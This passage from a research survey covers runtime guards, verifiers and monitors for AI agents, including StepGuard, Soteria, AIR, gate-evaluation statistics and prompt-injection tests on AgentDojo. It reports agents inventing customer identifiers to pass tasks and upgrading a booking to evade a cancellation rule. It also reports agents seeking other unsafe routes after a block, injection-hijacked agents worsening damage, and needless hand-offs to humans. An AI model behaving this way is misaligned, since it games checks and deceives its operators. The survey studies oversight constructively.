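Zheng and colleagues also tested their guard model, StepGuard, with a working agent. It reduced the average success rate of attacks on two benchmarks by 77.3 percent, while the agent's score on harmless tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. This test is more informative than one on recorded steps because the agent could respond to the guard, but it covers only one agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and attacks from published benchmarks.

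### What an evaluation should report

A single score can make a useless guard look good. R-Judge labels 52.7 percent of its records "unsafe". Many researchers report results on it as an F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) calculated that a judge that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models in its comparison. Accuracy has the same weakness when most cases belong to one class. Approving everything would have been 50 percent accurate in the simulated runs by Shang and colleagues, where half the cases were violations, but it would be 98 percent accurate if only 2 percent of an agent's runs contained a violation.

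Reporting both error rates solves this, provided the evaluation also gives the number of cases behind each one. If a guard raises no false alarms in 100 harmless runs, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, if violations occur in 5 percent of real runs and the guard catches 90 percent of them, more than two in five of its alarms would be false.

Evidence of this quality is still scarce. Dantas and colleagues graded the research behind nine principal claims about specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. They rated the certainty of the evidence for seven claims as very low, the bottom grade, because each of the seven rested on one or two studies in narrow domains.

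Ray proposes a minimum standard for evaluations of guards. They should state:

- the language in which the policy is written, the questions that a judge has to answer, and the facts that come from trusted records;
- the miss and false-block rates that the guard is meant to achieve, as well as any AUC;
- whether the agent can tell that the gate has blocked an action, with repeated runs of the same tasks with and without the gate;
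- which violations the developers used for calibration, why future violations should resemble them, and how much misleading text could raise the miss rate.

He also wants developers to say plainly when calibration has produced a gate that blocks everything. A company that can accept 5 percent misses and 10 percent false blocks should ask a supplier for a threshold at which the guard meets both limits on cases like the company's own, and for the number of steps in a typical task. At 10 percent false blocks per call, a harmless 20-step task would have about a 12 percent chance of finishing without interruption if the errors were independent.

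## What an agent does after it is blocked

A program's run ends when Schneider's monitor stops it, but an agent's run usually continues after a block. The refusal enters the model's context like any other tool result, and the model may then ask for missing information, give up, repeat the same request or look for another way to get the same result.

Error rates from recorded runs leave these reactions out, because the rest of a recording stays the same whatever a gate would have blocked.

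### Two systems that differ only after a block

Ray proves with a small example that no amount of data from runs without a gate can fill this gap. Two systems each propose two actions. The first action is a violation with probability *q*, and the judge gives every action the same score, so its scores don't help find violations. If the first action goes ahead, the second is always compliant. If the gate blocks the first action, system A still proposes a compliant second action, but system B proposes a violation with probability *p*.

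Suppose the operator will accept no violations at all. The gate then has to block every first action. It can allow system A's second action but must also block system B's. The expected number of compliant actions it blocks is

System A: 1 − *q*

System B: (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)

With *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, this is 0.9 for system A and 1.4 for system B. Without a gate, the two systems produce the same runs and the same ROC curve, so the operator can discover the difference only by blocking something.

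A gate can also do better if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In another of Ray's models, the judge gives the first proposal a high or low score, and the agent makes a second proposal if the gate blocks the first. The second proposal's score is uninformative, but the proposal is a violation 60 percent of the time if the blocked one scored high and 2 percent if it scored low. If the risk per run may not exceed 5 percent, the best gate with a memory blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and step number, and 1.14 for the best gate with a fixed rule for both steps.

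### Live runs with and without a gate

Ray also ran an agent on AgentDojo's tasks while prompt injections tried to hijack it. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. He compared no gate with two gates, each of which had a different judge and threshold, in 949 runs per condition:

| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
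| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped nearly all the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded in 560 runs even without a gate. The stricter gate still blocked 85 percent of calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4 to 16.3 percent. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant overall.

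A gate can block many calls and still stop few attacks. A third gate, which used Gemma-2-9B as its judge, blocked 35 percent of calls in the banking tasks at its strictest setting. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 runs, while task completion fell from 41 to 33 percent.

In a separate rerun, Ray compared outcomes for 389 combinations of task and attack. The stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray's explanation is that a block can push the agent onto a path where a different attack works.

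Some of these reversals may be noise. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded on these 389 combinations in the main test and 38 in the rerun, so at least seven outcomes changed for reasons unrelated to blocking. The five extra attacks under the stricter gate are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

### The verifier tax

A verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of an agent's unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5 percent of its tasks both correctly and safely. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most consequential result in their August 2026 survey. They call the gap the verifier tax and explain it by agents finding other unsafe routes after a block.

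The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), ran two small open models on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks, 2,970 runs in all. Each model was tested as a plain agent that acted directly and as a guarded agent that also planned each step and checked each proposed action against the company's rules. When the guarded agent rejected an action, it gave a reason and tried again. After three rejected attempts in one turn, the last proposal went ahead anyway, so the check did not always block a rejected action, though this happened in only 28 runs.

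| Model and tasks | Completed: plain | Completed: guarded | Completed without a violation: plain | Completed without a violation: guarded | Tokens used by guarded agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
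| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

The clearest drawback here is the extra computation, part of which was used for the planning step. Task completion hardly changed. Safe completion was also close to zero without the verifier, so blocking can't have caused the low rate.

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop involved invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to give personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, the shop's system accepted this, and the task counted as a success. Invented details appeared in 93.7 percent of this model's shop runs. This rate is hard to reconcile with the verifier intercepting 94 percent of violations, unless the 94 percent figure excludes most of these inventions. Sah and colleagues propose a gate in ordinary code that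 rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier step of the run.

They also report that agents rarely recovered from a block, with success rates after an intervention ranging from nearly zero to about 21 percent. But these agents rarely succeeded even when nothing was blocked. Guarded runs succeeded 21.3 percent of the time with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7 percent with rejections but no tool errors, and only 7.7 percent with both.

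Agents recovered in some cases. When an agent tried to change a customer's flights without checking who the customer was, the verifier rejected the call and named the missing check. The agent then asked for either a passport number or an email address and zip code, and completed the task safely. But in the 28 runs that reached the limit of three attempts, the verifier returned the same reason each time and the agent didn't correct the problem. Only one of those runs succeeded, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

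Dantas and colleagues suggest that refusals may be rare in models' training data, which would make mistakes more likely after a block. Each mistake would then lead to another unfamiliar situation. In imitation learning theory, when mistakes compound this way, an error rate of ε per step can produce a number of mistakes proportional to *T*²ε over *T* steps, instead of *T*ε. No study in their survey tested this explanation. They give the verifier tax their lowest certainty grade because nobody has replicated its figures.

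### When blocking raises the success rate

Reddy and colleagues found that blocking helped agents complete their tasks. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, their gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. When they repeated the experiment with three times as many runs, the gain was almost the same, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 percent.

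Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. In the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but that result comes from a single run.

The airline's tools carried out changes even when the rules forbade them. Once the agent had cancelled a booking it should have left alone, the final database was wrong and the task had failed. When the gate blocked the cancellation, the booking stayed intact and the agent had another chance to complete the task correctly. In one task, a customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules did not allow. The gate checked the booking itself, so the false information did not affect its decision. Agents with the gate succeeded in all 16 attempts, while those without it succeeded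 at most once in 16.

The invented "John Doe" had the opposite effect on the task. It broke a rule but led to the database that the benchmark expected, so a gate that blocked it would have removed a way to pass. In Ray's office tasks, there were no successful attacks to prevent, and the stricter gate mostly interfered with the work. The effect of blocking on task success thus depends largely on whether the blocked action would have ruined the task, advanced it dishonestly or been a legitimate part of it.

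The quality of the check also matters. Reddy and colleagues' gates looked up facts in the database, while Sah and colleagues' verifier was a small language model reading text. Reddy and colleagues also tested gates in a shop whose tools already rejected forbidden changes. With the gates, the success rate fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent. The difference could be due to chance, and much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected requests. Even on the airline tasks, a good block did not always lead the agent to succeed. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times.

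### Soteria: a verified plan to return to

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that verifies an agent's plan before any tool runs and monitors every call. After a refusal, the system uses the plan to guide the agent, so the agent doesn't have to improvise.

Take a request to cancel reservation RES123 under two rules. The agent must first check that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip, and the booking must be less than a day old. (The airline's full policy has further exceptions.) The model's first plan looks up the reservation, calculates its age and cancels it if it is recent enough. Soteria translates the plan and the rules into Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier, which checks three things:

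- Every call meets its tool's requirements.
- The plan can't get stuck partway.
- Every path through the plan follows the rules.

This plan fails because it allows the cancellation without first checking for flights already taken. The model receives the error and repairs the plan. It can retry up to eight times. If none succeeds, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules that remain unproved.

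The agent can still depart from the plan, so the monitor checks each call against the rules as well. Leaving the age of the booking aside, a run could go like this:

| Proposed call | Decision | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Look up RES123 | Allow | The reservation's details |
| Cancel RES123 | Block | An instruction to check for flown flights first |
| Check RES123 for flown flights | Allow | Confirmation that there are none |
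| Cancel RES123 | Allow | Confirmation of the cancellation |

During the run, the agent sees the remaining steps as a flowchart. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears. The agent may still make harmless calls outside the plan, such as looking up another reservation the customer mentions. A stricter mode forbids all unplanned calls.

Plans can also include obligations that a gate can't enforce, such as reading a file back after writing it. Dafny can prove that every successful path through the plan includes this step. But if the agent ignores the plan, the monitor can only report the omission at the end.

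He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and compared it with an agent without a guard, a language-model judge and two rule-based monitors, one of them AgentSpec. Soteria had no violations with any model. The table gives the share of tasks completed without a violation, with the best competing method in each case:

| Model | Airline: best other | Airline: Soteria | Shop: best other | Shop: Soteria | Files and documents: best other | Files and documents: Soteria |
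|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. This measure favors systems that block violations, because it counts a task completed with a violation as a failure. If violations are ignored, Opus without a guard completed 30.2 percent of the file and document tasks, compared with 18.6 percent for Soteria. Soteria's perfect compliance is also less surprising because the monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. They had a language model draft these rules, then checked and corrected them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark.

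Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec may be small in some cases. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria was limited to three planning retries and averaged 50.8 percent, while AgentSpec averaged 48.0 percent. Their confidence intervals overlapped. With this model, Soteria also cost about four times as much per airline task as the unguarded agent because it wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On the file and document tasks, which needed only one plan, Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent with all four models.

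Adding Soteria's monitor did not reduce task completion. With GPT-5.4-mini, an agent with a verified plan but no monitor completed 54 percent of the airline tasks, and completed 50 percent without a violation. With the monitor, both figures were 60 percent. The researchers did not test the monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much the plan helped agents recover from blocks.

### Giving a reason or asking a person

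Soteria's refusal message includes the missing step, and Reddy and colleagues' gates also give reasons. Reddy and colleagues point out that some of their gain may come from this information rather than from the block itself, but they did not compare their messages with a plain "not allowed".

Telling an agent why it was blocked can also help it satisfy a rule without respecting the rule's purpose. In one of He and colleagues' unguarded runs, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because business-class bookings qualify for cancellation. The researchers consider this a policy violation, but the run received full credit on the benchmark. Soteria's two cancellation rules would apparently allow the same workaround if the agent checked for flown flights and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade. A more detailed refusal would make such workarounds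 easier to find, so the rule has to exclude them.

Another response is to hand the decision to a person, which makes sense when an action is hard to undo and the gate can't confidently judge it. But Ray's stricter gate blocked nearly four calls out of five, and a person would have had to review all of them. With that many requests, people may stop reading them closely, as many of Claude Code's users did. In Ray's theory, a person is a safe fallback only if they always return an action that keeps the run within the policy.

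Agents can also refer too many tasks to people even when no guard blocks them. In one shop task, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guard made 11 calls to identify the customer, the order and the product, then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. With Soteria's plan, it completed the same exchange itself. Without a guard, the model made the expected change in only 57 percent of the shop tasks that required one, and it explicitly transferred 23 tasks to a person. A company that counts every referral as a safe outcome would overlook tasks that the agent could have completed.

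Dantas and colleagues suggest reserving hard blocks for severe violations that the monitor detects with high confidence, and using early warnings for the rest. ProbGuard's forecasts could give a person time to step in, if someone is available. In the driving test, that person would have had only seconds to act.

### Repairing damage afterwards

Some violations will get through any gate that relies on a fallible judge. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, describe a system for dealing with them after they happen. Its rules have a trigger, a check and a remedy, with the check and the remedy in plain English. One rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code:

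1. After the code has run, the agent checks whether it copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder.
2. If so, the agent deletes the copy and confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed there.
3. AIR ends the original task, since the run is already compromised.
4. The agent writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

In the paper's example, the new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system folders to users' folders. The rule covers more than the incident that prompted it, so it would also stop an agent from copying a harmless template. A company would need to review such rules, or each incident could lead to more false blocks.

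Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 as the agents' model. In simulated household tasks, AIR detected all 143 incidents and repaired 134. In web browsing, it detected 44 of 47 incidents and repaired 43. It raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browsing tasks, although the agent finished only 8 of the browsing tasks. The checks made safe tasks take 40 to 44 percent longer.

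For the code agent, the researchers considered only seven of 25 kinds of incident repairable, including copied files and untrusted installations. For the other 18, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online, AIR could only try to prevent a recurrence. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, some of its remedies were impossible, such as "restore deleted file".

AIR also relies on the agent that caused the incident to recognize it and clean up. That may work after an honest mistake, but an agent hijacked by a prompt injection could misjudge the damage or make it worse. Xiao and colleagues propose having the agent report its confidence, so AIR can pass doubtful cases to a person or a separate checker. To catch a hijacked agent, the checker would have to examine confident reports too.
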